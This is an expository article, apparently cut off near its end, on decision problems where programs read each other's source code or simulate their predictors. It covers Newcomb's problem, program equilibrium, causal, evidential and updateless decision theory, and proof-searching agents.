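# Decision problems in which agents read each other's source code or simulate their predictors

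## What does it mean for one agent to read or simulate another?

Decision theory studies how an agent should choose, given its aims and beliefs. Game theory studies choices whose results depend on what other agents choose. Most problems in either field assume that agents cannot inspect how another agent decides and can only guess at it from past behaviour. A smaller group of problems lets one agent inspect the procedure by which another decides. If that procedure is a computer program, anyone who has its source code can read it, run it or reason about it.

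These problems fall into two groups with separate origins. In one, a predictor forecasts an agent's choice and acts on the forecast before the agent chooses. In the other, two programs receive each other's code and then play a game.

### Predictors and program games

The first family descends from Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb formulated and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the standard form, in which the agent knows the whole setup. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable Predictor has already forecast the choice and put the million in the opaque box only if it forecast one-boxing.

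| | Predictor forecast one box | Predictor forecast two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Agent takes two boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The traditional story leaves the Predictor's method vague. Barnett's *What decision theory provides the best procedure for identifying the best action* reproduces a version by the philosopher Howard Sobel, in which the Predictor is a psychologist who got 199 of 200 earlier cases right. The psychologist might rely on genes, a study of the subject's childhood or answers to Rorschach tests. If the agent is a program, the method can be quite definite, because the Predictor can take a copy of the code and work out what the agent will do.

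The second family starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma. Two players choose, without communicating, to cooperate (C) or defect (D). Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, uses these payoffs, with the row player's first:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| C | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| D | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Switching from C to D raises a player's payoff by 1 and lowers the other player's by 2, whatever the other player does. So each player has a reason to defect, but if both defect, they get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get if both cooperated.

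In the program game, each player submits a program that reads the other program's code and then chooses C or D in the base game. A program may use the code it reads in any way. In episode 49 of the podcast AXRP (Filan, 2026), the computer scientist Caspar Oesterheld gives the example of a program that cooperates only if the fifth character of its opponent's code is an "a". Nobody has a reason to submit that program, but some others make mutual cooperation stable (a "program equilibrium"). These differ mainly in how they predict an opponent's behaviour from its code.

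### Comparing text, running code, proving things

The simplest method is to compare text. A program can cooperate if its opponent's code is identical to its own, and defect otherwise. This makes it hard to cheat but very brittle. Critch points out that a stray comment in one copy is enough to make both defect. In Oesterheld's example, two people independently write the same rule, one as "if equal, cooperate, else defect" and the other as "if different, defect, else cooperate". The two programs defect against each other because their text differs.

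Running the opponent avoids this, because the result depends on what the code does and not on how it is written. It is also the natural way to build a Predictor for a program. But if program A starts by running B on A's code, and B starts by running A on B's code, each run starts another and neither program ever returns an answer. Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014), in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, give this infinite regress as the reason to look for another approach.

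A program can prove facts about its opponent's code without running it, much as a programmer can see that a function whose only line is "return C" will return C on any input. Proofs can also cover cases where running the code would loop. A result called Löb's theorem makes this possible even for two programs when each one's action depends on finding a proof about the other.

Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951 that no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether it has a given behaviour, unless every program has that behaviour or none does. A program that forecasts its opponent therefore needs a default for when the forecast fails, and the choice of default matters a great deal.

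### How a program can refer to itself

A program that compares its opponent's text with its own needs its own text. So does a program that wants to know what its opponent will do *against it*. The organisers of a game could simply hand each program a copy of itself, but they do not have to. The obvious worry is that a program containing its own full text would have to contain a copy of that copy, and so on without end. It can get by with a template instead. Here is a complete program in the language Python:

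`c = 'c = %r; print(c %% c)'; print(c % c)`

The part in quotation marks is a template for the whole line, with a gap at `%r`. The last instruction fills the gap with the template itself, in quotation marks, and prints the result, which matches the original line exactly. The program uses one piece of text twice, once as an instruction and once as data. Programs like this are called quines, after the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine.

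A theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938 guarantees that a program can reconstruct its own source code and then do any computation on it, such as printing it, comparing it with other code, running it, or passing it to a simulated opponent. A program's instructions can therefore refer to "my source code". The counterpart in arithmetic is the diagonal lemma, which produces sentences that refer to themselves. Barasz and colleagues informally call both techniques "quining".

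### Formal systems, proofs and the box

A formal system is a precise language with axioms and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. The usual example is Peano Arithmetic, whose axioms describe the whole numbers. A proof is a finite list of lines, each either an axiom or derived from earlier lines by a rule. The main rule, modus ponens, derives "q" from "p" and "if p then q". Checking a proof takes no insight, so a program can search for one by checking every possible text in order of length.

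Peano Arithmetic is about numbers, but it can also describe programs, because a program's code is a string of characters and any string can be encoded as a number, called its Gödel number. "Program A returns C when given the code of B" then becomes a statement of arithmetic. Proofs are strings too, so the system can also express statements about what it can prove. Logicians write □p for "the system has a proof of p". Critch adds a length limit, writing □ₖp for "the system has a proof of p that is at most k characters long". He counts characters rather than lines because a proof with only three lines can still be too long to fit on any physical computer.

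A formal system is sound if it proves only true statements, and consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. Every sound system is consistent, but some consistent systems are unsound. For example, Peano Arithmetic with the added axiom "Peano Arithmetic is inconsistent" is unsound because the axiom is false, but it is consistent by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The difference matters for a program that cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. If the program's formal system is sound, the program is unexploitable, meaning that it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it, but consistency alone does not guarantee this.

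"There is no proof of p" (¬□p) also differs from "there is a proof that p is false" (□¬p), though the two are easy to confuse. DefectBot is Barasz and colleagues' name for a program that always defects. Peano Arithmetic proves that DefectBot defects, but it does not prove that there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. To do that, it would have to rule out ever proving a falsehood about DefectBot, which amounts to proving its own consistency. Gödel showed that no consistent system of this kind can do so.

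### What the decision theories recommend

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule: choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule: choose the act that would be the best news, judged by probabilities conditional on the act. Both rules weight the value of each outcome o by a probability and add up. They use different probabilities for an act a:

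- EDT: sum over outcomes of P(o | a) × value(o)
- CDT: sum over outcomes of P(o | do(a)) × value(o)

The first is an ordinary conditional probability. The "do" in the second, which Barnett takes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl, stands for an intervention. An intervention sets the act from outside and changes its effects accordingly, but leaves everything else as it was, including whatever would normally have led to the act.

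Suppose the Predictor in Newcomb's problem is right 99% of the time, whichever choice the agent makes. For EDT the choice is then strong evidence about the opaque box:

- One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT recommends one-boxing. For CDT the contents of the box are not an effect of the choice, so the probability that it is full is some number q, the same in both sums:

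- One box: q × $1,000,000
- Two boxes: q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead for every value of q. A follower of CDT need not doubt the Predictor to reach this result. She can be nearly certain that the opaque box is empty because she is about to take both, and the calculation still favors taking both.

The standard complaint against CDT is that one-boxers end up rich. Defenders of CDT reply that the problem rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who finds a million would have had $1,001,000 by taking both boxes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can grant that a rational person would cultivate a disposition to one-box before the Predictor looks, and still hold that two-boxing is rational once the boxes are in place. The two sides can therefore agree that one-boxers get richer but disagree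 about whether that makes one-boxing rational.

Wei Dai later proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) in a 2009 forum post, *Towards a New Decision Theory*. A UDT agent chooses the policy that is best as judged before it observes anything, and it treats its choice as the output of its algorithm wherever anyone runs or predicts that algorithm. A policy assigns an action to every observation the agent might make. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing that bears on the forecast, so a policy is a choice of one box or two. If the algorithm outputs "one box", the Predictor's model of it does too 99% of the time, and the expected payoff is $990,000. If the algorithm outputs "two boxes", the expected payoff is $11,000. EDT gives the same figures, but UDT justifies them on the grounds that the Predictor's forecast depends on the same computation as the choice.

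The same split appears in the Prisoner's Dilemma when the opponent is an exact copy. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) describes two identical deterministic agents who know they are identical and cannot communicate. CDT holds fixed the probability p that the copy cooperates.

| | Cooperate | Defect | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | 2p + 0(1 − p) = 2p | 3p + 1(1 − p) = 2p + 1 | Defect |
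| EDT | 1 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 2 | 0 × 3 + 1 × 1 = 1 | Cooperate |
| UDT | both copies output C: 2 | both copies output D: 1 | Cooperate |

EDT can favor cooperating even when the copy is imperfect. If the opponent matches the agent's act 90% of the time, the expected payoff under EDT is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 for cooperating and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.2 for defecting.

Soares and Fallenstein think CDT gets this case wrong. Their strongest argument is that a CDT agent's choice depends on whether it can rewrite its own code before or after being copied. If it can do so just before, it will rewrite itself to cooperate, since the copy will inherit the change. If it can do so only just after, it will decline, since the change no longer affects the other agent. Its aims and the payoffs are the same at both times. Many philosophers accept that CDT agents behave this way and hold that defecting against one's own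 copy is rational.

EDT has its own difficulty here, because a deterministic agent that knows its own code well enough may be certain that it will defect. Any probability conditional on its cooperating is then undefined, since calculating it requires dividing by zero. This situation is unusual for people, but less so for programs that can read their own code.

### The two ideas inside UDT

UDT tells an agent to choose a policy instead of an act, and to treat its choice as the output of an algorithm. One could adopt either proposal without the other. Only the second matters in the copy case, because the agents have nothing to observe and so choosing a policy amounts to choosing an act. An agent that picks the best policy by CDT's standards will still hold the copy's policy fixed and defect.

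Counterfactual mugging, in the form Dai gives it, shows what the first proposal adds. An agent has $100, and a forecaster tosses a fair coin. On heads, the forecaster asks for the $100. On tails, the forecaster pays the agent $10,000 if the agent would have handed over the money on heads. With a perfect forecaster, a policy of paying is worth ½ × $0 + ½ × $10,100 = $5,050, and a policy of refusing is worth ½ × $100 + ½ × $100 = $100. But an agent that has seen heads and chooses its act given that result compares $0 with $100 and refuses.

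The LessWrong entry *Updateless Decision Theory* applies CDT and EDT to this problem, assuming the agent gives no weight to the possibility that it is the forecaster's simulation. An EDT agent agrees to pay if asked before the coin falls, but refuses afterwards. It fully accounts for the link between its choice and the forecast, and fails only because it updates on heads. A CDT agent refuses even before the coin falls if the forecaster has already copied it, because its choice can no longer affect what the copy does. UDT pays, and it needs both proposals to do so.

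Dai's first version ignored the observation when weighing outcomes but still picked the action for each observation separately, which can fail. Suppose an agent sees a coin toss, then picks $10 or $20, and gets the money only if it would have picked the same amount had the coin landed the other way. If it assigns probability s to picking $20 in that other case, then picking $20 has an expected value of 20s and picking $10 has an expected value of 10(1 − s), so it picks $10 whenever s is below one third. Dai fixed this by having the agent compare whole policies. It then chooses "always pick $20", which earns $20, the most any policy can earn.

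The other proposal has a more serious problem. It requires reasoning about a mathematical impossibility, since it asks what would follow if an algorithm that in fact returns D returned C. Soares and Fallenstein concede that nobody has a satisfactory formal account of this. The answer looks obvious when the opponent is an exact copy, but much less so when the opponent runs different code and reaches the same answer by another route.

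### Lewis's bridge

The philosopher David Lewis thought that the Predictor and the copy, which divide the same theories, pose a single puzzle. His *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* (1979) restates the dilemma with Newcomb's money. Each of two prisoners may take a visible $1,000. A prisoner who leaves it gets nothing for doing so, but the other prisoner then receives $1,000,000. Each prisoner can therefore take a thousand and may also get a million, but nothing she does now affects whether she gets the million. She gets it if and only if her partner leaves his thousand. Newcomb's problem differs only in that she gets the million if and only if the Predictor forecasts that she will leave her own thousand.

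Lewis closes the gap by relaxing the requirements on the Predictor. The forecast can come after the choice, as long as the choice has no effect on it. In fact, no one has to make a forecast, provided the million depends on some process whose result could support one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her predicament and seeing what it does. The replica could be a living person or a computer program, and it can be a poor likeness. The most readily available replica is the other prisoner, who is in the same predicament, so his choice serves as the forecast.

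How accurate the process must be for EDT to recommend leaving the thousand depends on r, the ratio of the small prize to the large one. Let A be the agent's probability that the process is right given that she takes the thousand, and B the probability that it is right given that she leaves it. Under EDT, the expected payoff is B × $1,000,000 for leaving the thousand and (1 − A) × $1,000,000 + $1,000 for taking it. Leaving is better when the average of A and B exceeds (1 + r)/2. In Newcomb's problem r is 0.001, so the threshold is 0.5005, barely better than a coin toss. The same formula applies to the 2, 0, 3, 1 table, where defecting gains 1 and the other's cooperation is worth 2. There r is ½ and the threshold is 0.75. A 90% match exceeds this threshold, but a casual resemblance may not.

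This bears on the usual objection to Lewis, that the two problems differ in what the chooser knows. Newcomb's problem includes a reliable Predictor, while nothing in the bare Prisoner's Dilemma gives a player reason to think the other will choose alike. Lewis grants that below the threshold every theory recommends taking the thousand, which removes the puzzle, but he would still call the case a version of Newcomb's problem. His identity is best read as a claim about structure, and the interesting cases are those where the players are similar enough for the theories to disagree. The identity doesn't settle what to do in those cases, and Lewis himself favored taking the thousand in both problems, however alike the prisoners were.

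Programs need not guess how similar they are, because an opponent that has an agent's source code can run the same algorithm that will make the agent's choice. For this reason, Barasz and colleagues describe the Prisoner's Dilemma with exchanged source code as analogous to Newcomb's problem. The two problems differ in that each program in the exchange both predicts and is predicted, whereas in Newcomb's problem only the Predictor predicts. Prediction also goes both ways in a variant called agent simulates predictor, where the agent has enough computing power to work out the Predictor's forecast before it chooses.

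## What should an agent do when it can simulate its predictor?

Gary Drescher, who wrote the book *Good and Real*, proposed the "agent simulates predictor" problem in April 2010. Vladimir Slepnev published it on the forum LessWrong in 2011 as an example of how agents with a lot of computing power can do worse than agents with little. In the comments, Drescher credited Wei Dai and others with earlier Prisoner's Dilemma cases that raise a similar difficulty.

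The boxes and prizes are those of Newcomb's problem. The Predictor has too little computing power to run the agent, but it knows which decision theory the agent follows and how much the agent can compute, and it bases its prediction on these two facts. The agent has the Predictor's code and enough computing power to run it from start to finish before choosing.

In Drescher's version, the agent follows UDT. It runs the Predictor and obtains the forecast. Because the forecast is now a mathematical fact, the agent does not regard it as depending on its choice. If the forecast is one-boxing, the opaque box is full, and taking both boxes brings $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000. If the forecast is two-boxing, taking both brings $1,000 instead of nothing. So the agent takes both boxes in either case.

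The Predictor can follow the same reasoning without running anything, so it concludes that the agent will take both boxes and leaves the opaque box empty. The agent computes this forecast, takes both boxes and gets $1,000. A weaker UDT agent that couldn't run the Predictor would have treated the forecast as depending on its own algorithm and taken one box. A Predictor able to work that out would have put $1 million in the opaque box.

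### Can the forecast be right?

The story is consistent. The Predictor forecasts two-boxing, the agent correctly computes that forecast, and the agent two-boxes, so both are right about what will happen. It can look contradictory because the Predictor takes account of what the agent will do, while the agent treats the forecast as settled whatever it does.

Other agents would cause trouble. A deterministic agent that knows the forecast can follow one of four rules:

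| Agent's rule | Forecasts that would be correct | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box whatever the forecast | One box | $1,000,000 |
| Take both boxes whatever the forecast | Two boxes | $1,000 |
| Do what the Predictor forecast | Either | $1,000,000 or $1,000 |
| Do the opposite of the forecast | Neither | $1,001,000 if the forecast is one box, $0 if it is two |

If an agent does whatever the Predictor forecast, either forecast would be correct, so the problem must specify which one the Predictor makes. The payoff of an agent that does the opposite depends on how the Predictor treats agents it cannot forecast. If the Predictor fills the box for such agents with probability y, the expected payoff is $1,001,000 × y, which beats reliable one-boxing only if y is above 1000/1001. If the Predictor leaves the box empty whenever its reasoning fails, the agent gets nothing.

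### Doing the opposite of the forecast

An agent that can simulate its predictor can compute the forecast of its own act and then do the opposite. This is called diagonalisation, after a method of proof due to Georg Cantor. Vladimir Nesov explains it through the halting problem in *Predictability of Decisions and the Diagonal Method* (2012). Suppose an algorithm could tell whether any given program eventually stops. Then someone could write a program that runs this algorithm on its own code, loops forever if the answer is "stops", and stops if the answer is "loops". The answer would be wrong, so no such algorithm exists. This rules out a predictor that works on every program, but many programs are still easy to predict.

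The philosopher Michael Scriven had used the same move to argue that some human behaviour is unpredictable even in principle. His *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior* (1965) describes a person who cares more about proving a forecast wrong than about which option he gets. The predictor keeps its forecast secret, but the chooser has all the predictor's information and enough time to work out what it implies. If it implies that he will pick A, he works this out and picks something else. So the information either contains a falsehood or implies no forecast.

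Scriven concluded that determinism does not guarantee predictability. Someone could still explain the choice afterwards by exact laws, but nobody could have inferred it beforehand from information the chooser also had. He noted that programming a computer to behave this way would be simple.

A chooser who copies the predictor's calculation can violate its final forecast, however many times the predictor reverses that forecast to allow for the chooser's reaction. David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson make this point in *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), but they object to Scriven's argument because the two parties may not both have time to finish. The argument requires the predictor to have enough computing power to finish its calculation, since otherwise its failure shows only that it was too weak. It also requires the chooser, whom they call the avoider, to have enough to finish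 copying that calculation. But the more one party calculates, the more the other may need to. Lewis and Richardson call the assumption that both can finish the Compatibility Premise, and they see no reason to accept it.

Simulation can fail when the predictor and the avoider each work by running the other. Suppose that simulating one step takes one step, and that each party then needs ten more steps to use the result. If the predictor takes P steps and the avoider takes A, the predictor can finish only if P is at least A + 10, and the avoider can finish only if A is at least P + 10. Both can finish only if P is at least P + 20, which is impossible.

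| Predictor's limit | Avoider's limit | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 steps | 1,000 steps | The avoider runs out of steps and falls back on a default act. The predictor sees this and forecasts correctly. |
| 1,000 steps | 1,000,000 steps | The predictor runs out of steps and guesses. The avoider has the guess by about step 1,010 and does the opposite. |

For any avoider there could be a predictor with enough steps to finish, and for any predictor there could be an avoider with enough. Lewis and Richardson think Scriven wrongly inferred from those two harmless claims that both could have enough steps against each other. Giving the avoider unlimited time does not fix the argument, because the predictor could then have unlimited time too, and neither would ever stop unless both could have enough steps after all. Scriven's argument still supports the weaker result that every predictor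 could meet some avoider it cannot predict.

The step counts assume that the predictor has to run its target, but it often doesn't. A program might calculate for a billion steps, throw the result away and return "one box". Anyone who reads the last line can forecast its output in a few steps. The Predictor in Drescher's problem has a similar shortcut, because the agent takes both boxes whatever the result of its long calculation. A shortcut doesn't help against an avoider that has enough steps to copy it, because the avoider will do the opposite of that forecast too. But Drescher's agent is not an avoider. If it computes that the Predictor forecast two-boxing, proving the forecast wrong would cost it $1,000, so it lacks the motive that Scriven's argument requires.

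### What the decision theories recommend

CDT recommends taking both boxes, as it does in the ordinary problem. The agent now knows whether the opaque box is full, so the probability q in the earlier calculation is 0 or 1, but taking both boxes is still worth $1,000 more.

In the ordinary problem, EDT recommends one-boxing because the choice is evidence about the contents of the box. Once the agent has computed the forecast, its choice tells it nothing more about the contents, so EDT switches to two-boxing. Given a forecast of two-boxing, the expected payoff is $0 for one box and $1,000 for both. If the agent is also certain that the Predictor is right, EDT again requires division by zero, as it did for an agent certain of its own act. An agent that allows even a tiny chance of acting against the forecast avoids this and takes both boxes.

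UDT's recommendation depends on how one makes the theory precise. Under UDT, the agent chooses as if it had not yet made its observations, but it calculated the forecast rather than observing it. If the agent may use every mathematical fact it can work out, it assigns the forecast probability 1 whatever it supposes about its own output, and therefore two-boxes. This is Drescher's reading, and models in which the agent searches for proofs formalize it.

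One could instead count the computed forecast as an observation. A policy then assigns an act to each possible forecast, which gives the four rules in the table above. If the Predictor leaves the box empty whenever it cannot forecast one-boxing, "take one box whatever the forecast" is the best rule that reliably earns the million. UDT would recommend either that rule or "do what the Predictor forecast", the latter only if the Predictor would forecast one-boxing for an agent that follows it.

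The agent can also let the forecast vary with its algorithm's supposed output, since the Predictor's reasoning is about that algorithm. This again favours one-boxing, but the agent has to suppose that a calculation it has just completed came out differently. That is mathematically impossible, and how to reason about such impossibilities is an unsolved problem for UDT. Functional decision theory, developed by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is a close relative of UDT. In discussing it, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz asks why the agent should not instead suppose that it is the kind of agent that picks a given option, which is an ordinary possibility. In Drescher's problem, this would help with the Predictor, which treats different kinds of agent differently, but the agent would still have to set aside what it had computed about its own case.

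### A transparent box

An agent that can compute the forecast knows what is in the opaque box as surely as if it could look inside. The problem can therefore be compared with a version of Newcomb's problem, also due to Drescher, in which both boxes are transparent. In that version, the Predictor fills the box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing it full, would take only that box.

CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes after looking. *Problematic Problems for TDT* notes that agents following UDT and related theories may well keep one-boxing, even if the Predictor sometimes errs. Suppose it errs 1% of the time. An agent that takes one box if it sees the million and both otherwise expects 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. An agent that always takes both expects 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

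| | Ordinary Newcomb | Transparent box | Agent simulates predictor |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDT | Two boxes | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| EDT | One box | Two boxes | Two boxes, once it has computed the forecast |
| UDT | One box | One box, if the box is full | Depends on whether it sets its calculations aside |

CDT and EDT treat information the same way whether the agent observed it or calculated it. The distinction matters a great deal for UDT, which was designed not to update on observations.

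The problems also differ in what the Predictor can do. With a transparent box, it can model the agent in front of a full box even if it will later leave the real box empty. In agent simulates predictor, the agent learns the forecast by running the Predictor's own code, and a correct run gives the forecast that the Predictor really makes. The Predictor therefore cannot show a modelled agent one forecast and then make another, unless it tampers with the modelled agent's arithmetic. It also has to understand an agent that can think for much longer than it can, whereas the Predictor in the transparent version usually has as much computing power as it needs.

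### Does the problem penalise knowledge?

No decision theory can do well in every problem someone might invent, because a problem could fine every agent that does not choose the first option in alphabetical order. Yudkowsky and Soares count Newcomb's problem as fair because the payoff depends on what the agent chooses, not on how it arrives at the choice. The forum post *Is agent simulates predictor a fair problem* raises doubts about whether Drescher's problem is fair in this sense. The Predictor can reliably forecast only agents below some level of complexity, so the agent's algorithm seems to matter as well as its choice.

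Three agents can all take one box and still get different payoffs. The first is a single line of code that returns "one box". The second runs the Predictor for a million steps, ignores the result and returns "one box". The Predictor can read both programs, so both agents get the million. This shows that neither knowledge nor computing power by itself reduces an agent's payoff. The third agent also returns "one box", but its code is so tangled that the Predictor cannot tell what it will do, so the Predictor leaves the box empty and the agent gets nothing.

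The payoff therefore depends on both what the agent does and whether a weak Predictor can work it out, so the third agent's treatment is unfair. The charge of unfairness is weaker in Drescher's own case, where the Predictor understands the agent and predicts its choice correctly. There, the agent loses the million because it would use its knowledge to take both boxes.

Commenters on the post disagree about how much fairness matters. One replies that the problem captures something real about bargaining, and that a decision theory should handle the problems its users will face, whether or not they are fair. Another lists three basically equivalent classes of problem that are fair to UDT, and grants that the agent-simulates-predictor problem fits none of them. Ordinary programs with limited computing power also fall outside all three classes, so the problem's exclusion may only show how little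 the existing definitions cover.

In a third reply, the agent faces a long series of such problems, and each Predictor has enough computing power to know how all the earlier rounds went. The Predictors forecast by a method that learns patterns in mathematical facts, and they eventually learn the agent's policy whatever its code looks like, so in the long run only the agent's behaviour matters. But this changes Drescher's problem, in which the agent chooses only once. If later Predictors learn from earlier choices, even a CDT agent may have a reason to take one box now, because doing so helps to fill later boxes.

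### The case for taking both boxes

Two-boxing is easier to defend here than in the ordinary problem, where the agent does not know what is in the opaque box and a one-boxer can say that her choice is the best evidence she has of its contents. Here the agent has computed that the Predictor forecast two-boxing, so it knows that the opaque box is empty. It can take both boxes and get $1,000, or take only the opaque box and get nothing. Giving up the $1,000 would not benefit anyone else, and no later Predictor would learn from it.

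The reply to the complaint that two-boxers end up poor is the same as in the ordinary problem, namely that the one-boxer is richer only because the Predictor offered it better options. *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* observes that even causal decision theorists favour committing to one box in advance if possible. But this agent made no such commitment, and wishing it had does not change what is in the box.

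An advocate of one-boxing will answer that if an agent reliably takes one box and the Predictor can read it, the agent never computes a forecast of two-boxing, so the case in which its rule looks foolish never arises. If the Predictor errs 1% of the time, the case does arise, and leaving the thousand behind costs an average of $10 per game. Always taking both boxes costs far more, lowering the expected payoff from $990,000 to $11,000. The agent can't safely save the $10 by taking both boxes only when the Predictor forecasts it, because either forecast would then be correct, and the Predictor could forecast two-boxing.

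The defender of two-boxing asks which act is best for an agent that already knows the box is empty, and it is hard to dispute that the answer is to take both. The one-boxer instead compares rules by how much they earn across the forecasts they would bring about, and two-boxing loses by that standard. They disagree about whether a rational agent should keep to the best rule when breaking it would earn more.

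### Could the agent be the simulation?

Some people have tried to derive one-boxing from CDT itself. *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (Aaronson, 2005) discusses their idea, which is that the Predictor may make its forecast by simulating the agent. An agent facing the boxes then cannot tell whether it is the real agent or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causes the Predictor to fill the real box or leave it empty, without backward causation.

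*Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) works through the case where the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent. One-boxing gains $1,000,000 if the agent is the simulation and loses $1,000 if it is real, so its expected gain over two-boxing is 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500. Any probability of being the simulation above 1/1001 is enough to favor one-boxing.

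*Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post that makes the same case, assumes that a simulated agent cares how much money the real one gets, and concedes that this may be where the theory fails. It also assumes that a reliable predictor is almost certainly a reliable simulator, because an agent could outwit the predictor using any part of its thinking that the predictor failed to model. A commenter argues that uncertainty about one's own identity is quite ordinary and poses no problem for CDT. For example, someone might know from family lore that she descends from a famous person without knowing whether she is the grandchild or the great-grandchild.

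When the Predictor is less accurate, the agent needs to judge how likely it is to be the simulation. Cooper and colleagues model a 75% accurate Predictor as one that tosses a coin, fills the box at random on heads, and simulates the agent on tails. Philosophers disagree about whether the agent should then think it has a quarter or a third chance of being the simulation, but CDT recommends one-boxing either way. More generally, Cooper and colleagues show that CDT can endorse the policy that looks best in advance if the agent has suitable beliefs about where it is, provided that other parties' behaviour varies smoothly with the agent's probabilities of acting. They also prove that no reasonable theory of such beliefs can achieve this in every problem where that behaviour changes abruptly, as it does when a Predictor fills the box only for agents certain to take one box.

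The argument fails in the agent-simulates-predictor problem, where the Predictor has too few steps to simulate the agent. Suppose the Predictor takes 1,000 steps and the agent has just spent 1,010 steps running it to the end. A simulation inside the Predictor could not have got that far, because the Predictor would have stopped first. Once the agent finishes the calculation, its probability of being the simulation is therefore zero, and CDT again recommends taking both boxes.

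Cooper and colleagues mention a looser version, in which an agent should identify with anything certain to act as it does, including a forecast that the Predictor reached by abstract reasoning. That version would nominally cover Drescher's Predictor, but the agent would have to believe, after a long calculation, that it might be a short argument about itself that includes none of that calculation. Their main setting also excludes agents that can work out where they are from their information, and here the agent can do so because it has completed the calculation. The simulation argument is more plausible before the agent starts calculating, since a Predictor with 1,000 steps could still simulate the opening steps of the agent's deliberation.

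## Why can extra computing power cost a proof-searching agent the prize?

The argument that a powerful agent will two-box relies on an informal idea of what the agent can work out. Checking that argument requires an agent whose reasoning is fully specified. Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, credits Vladimir Slepnev with a precise model of such an agent. Slepnev's agent is a program inside a larger program that represents its world. It has the source code of both programs and acts only on what it can prove.

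### Choosing by proof

Soares and Fallenstein call their version of this agent proof-based UDT. It is short enough to give in full:

```
for each outcome, from best to worst:
    for each policy, in a fixed order:
        if Peano Arithmetic proves "if the agent follows
        this policy, this outcome results":
            follow this policy
follow a default policy
```

In Newcomb's problem, a policy is just a choice of one box or two. The algorithm doesn't need to be told where in the world its copies are or who is predicting it. If the Predictor runs the agent's code, the search will find a proof that uses that fact.

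The algorithm must also detect when no proof exists, which it can't do by searching, because there are infinitely many possible proofs to check. Soares and Fallenstein therefore give it a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any program ever stops. They justify this by saying that the algorithm defines a good choice and nobody is meant to run it.

Take the standard Newcomb problem, with a Predictor that runs the agent's code and fills the opaque box if the result is "one box". Anyone can read two facts off the code of this world without studying the agent at all:

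- If the agent takes one box, it gets $1,000,000.
- If the agent takes both boxes, it gets $1,000.

The agent first searches for a proof that some action yields the best outcome, $1,001,000. Suppose Peano Arithmetic proved that taking both boxes yields this much. The agent would find the proof, take both boxes and get $1,000, so Peano Arithmetic would have proved a falsehood. If Peano Arithmetic is sound, there is no such proof, and the same reasoning rules out a proof that taking one box yields $1,001,000. The agent then searches for a proof that some action yields $1,000,000, finds one for taking one box, and takes one box.

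### An agent with stronger axioms than its Predictor

Suppose the Predictor forecasts by searching for proofs about the agent instead of running it, so that both parties reason in the same way but with different resources. One uses Peano Arithmetic, and the other uses ZFC, the axioms of set theory on which most mathematicians rely. ZFC is much stronger. It can describe the whole numbers as a set and prove that the axioms of Peano Arithmetic are true of them, so it proves that Peano Arithmetic is sound. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove even its own consistency.

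Both results below use one lemma. Let P be a program that returns 1 or 2, and suppose ZFC has a short proof that P stops within some stated number of steps. Then ZFC has a short proof of this:

P returns 1 if and only if Peano Arithmetic proves that P returns 1.

The right-to-left direction holds because ZFC proves that whatever Peano Arithmetic proves is true. The left-to-right direction holds because P stops. Its run is a finite list of states, each following from the one before, and Peano Arithmetic can prove what P returns by going through the list. Writing out this proof in the obvious way takes on the order of N² characters for a run of N steps, since each step may need a description of up to N symbols of memory. But ZFC can prove that such a proof exists without including it in full. This takes little more than stating the limit, and a limit of a billion steps takes ten digits to state.

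In the first case, the agent searches ZFC proofs of up to N characters, where N is large. The Predictor searches Peano Arithmetic without limit. If the Predictor finds a proof that the agent one-boxes, it fills the opaque box. If it finds a proof that the agent two-boxes, or no proof either way, it leaves the box empty.

The agent's search has a limit, so the lemma applies to the agent. ZFC can then show what each choice would bring:

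1. Suppose the agent takes one box. By the lemma, Peano Arithmetic proves that it does. The Predictor finds this proof and fills the box, and the agent gets $1,000,000.
2. Suppose the agent takes both boxes. Peano Arithmetic is sound, so it has no proof that the agent takes one. The Predictor leaves the box empty, and the agent gets $1,000.

Both proofs are short enough to fall within the agent's limit. The rest of the argument is the same as in the standard problem. If the agent found a ZFC proof that some action yields $1,001,000, it would take that action and get a different payoff. ZFC could prove this by tracing the agent's finite run, so ZFC would be inconsistent. Assuming ZFC is consistent, the agent finds no proof for $1,001,000, then finds the proof that taking one box yields $1,000,000, and takes one box. Because its run is finite, Peano Arithmetic proves that it takes one box,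 and the Predictor has filled the opaque box.

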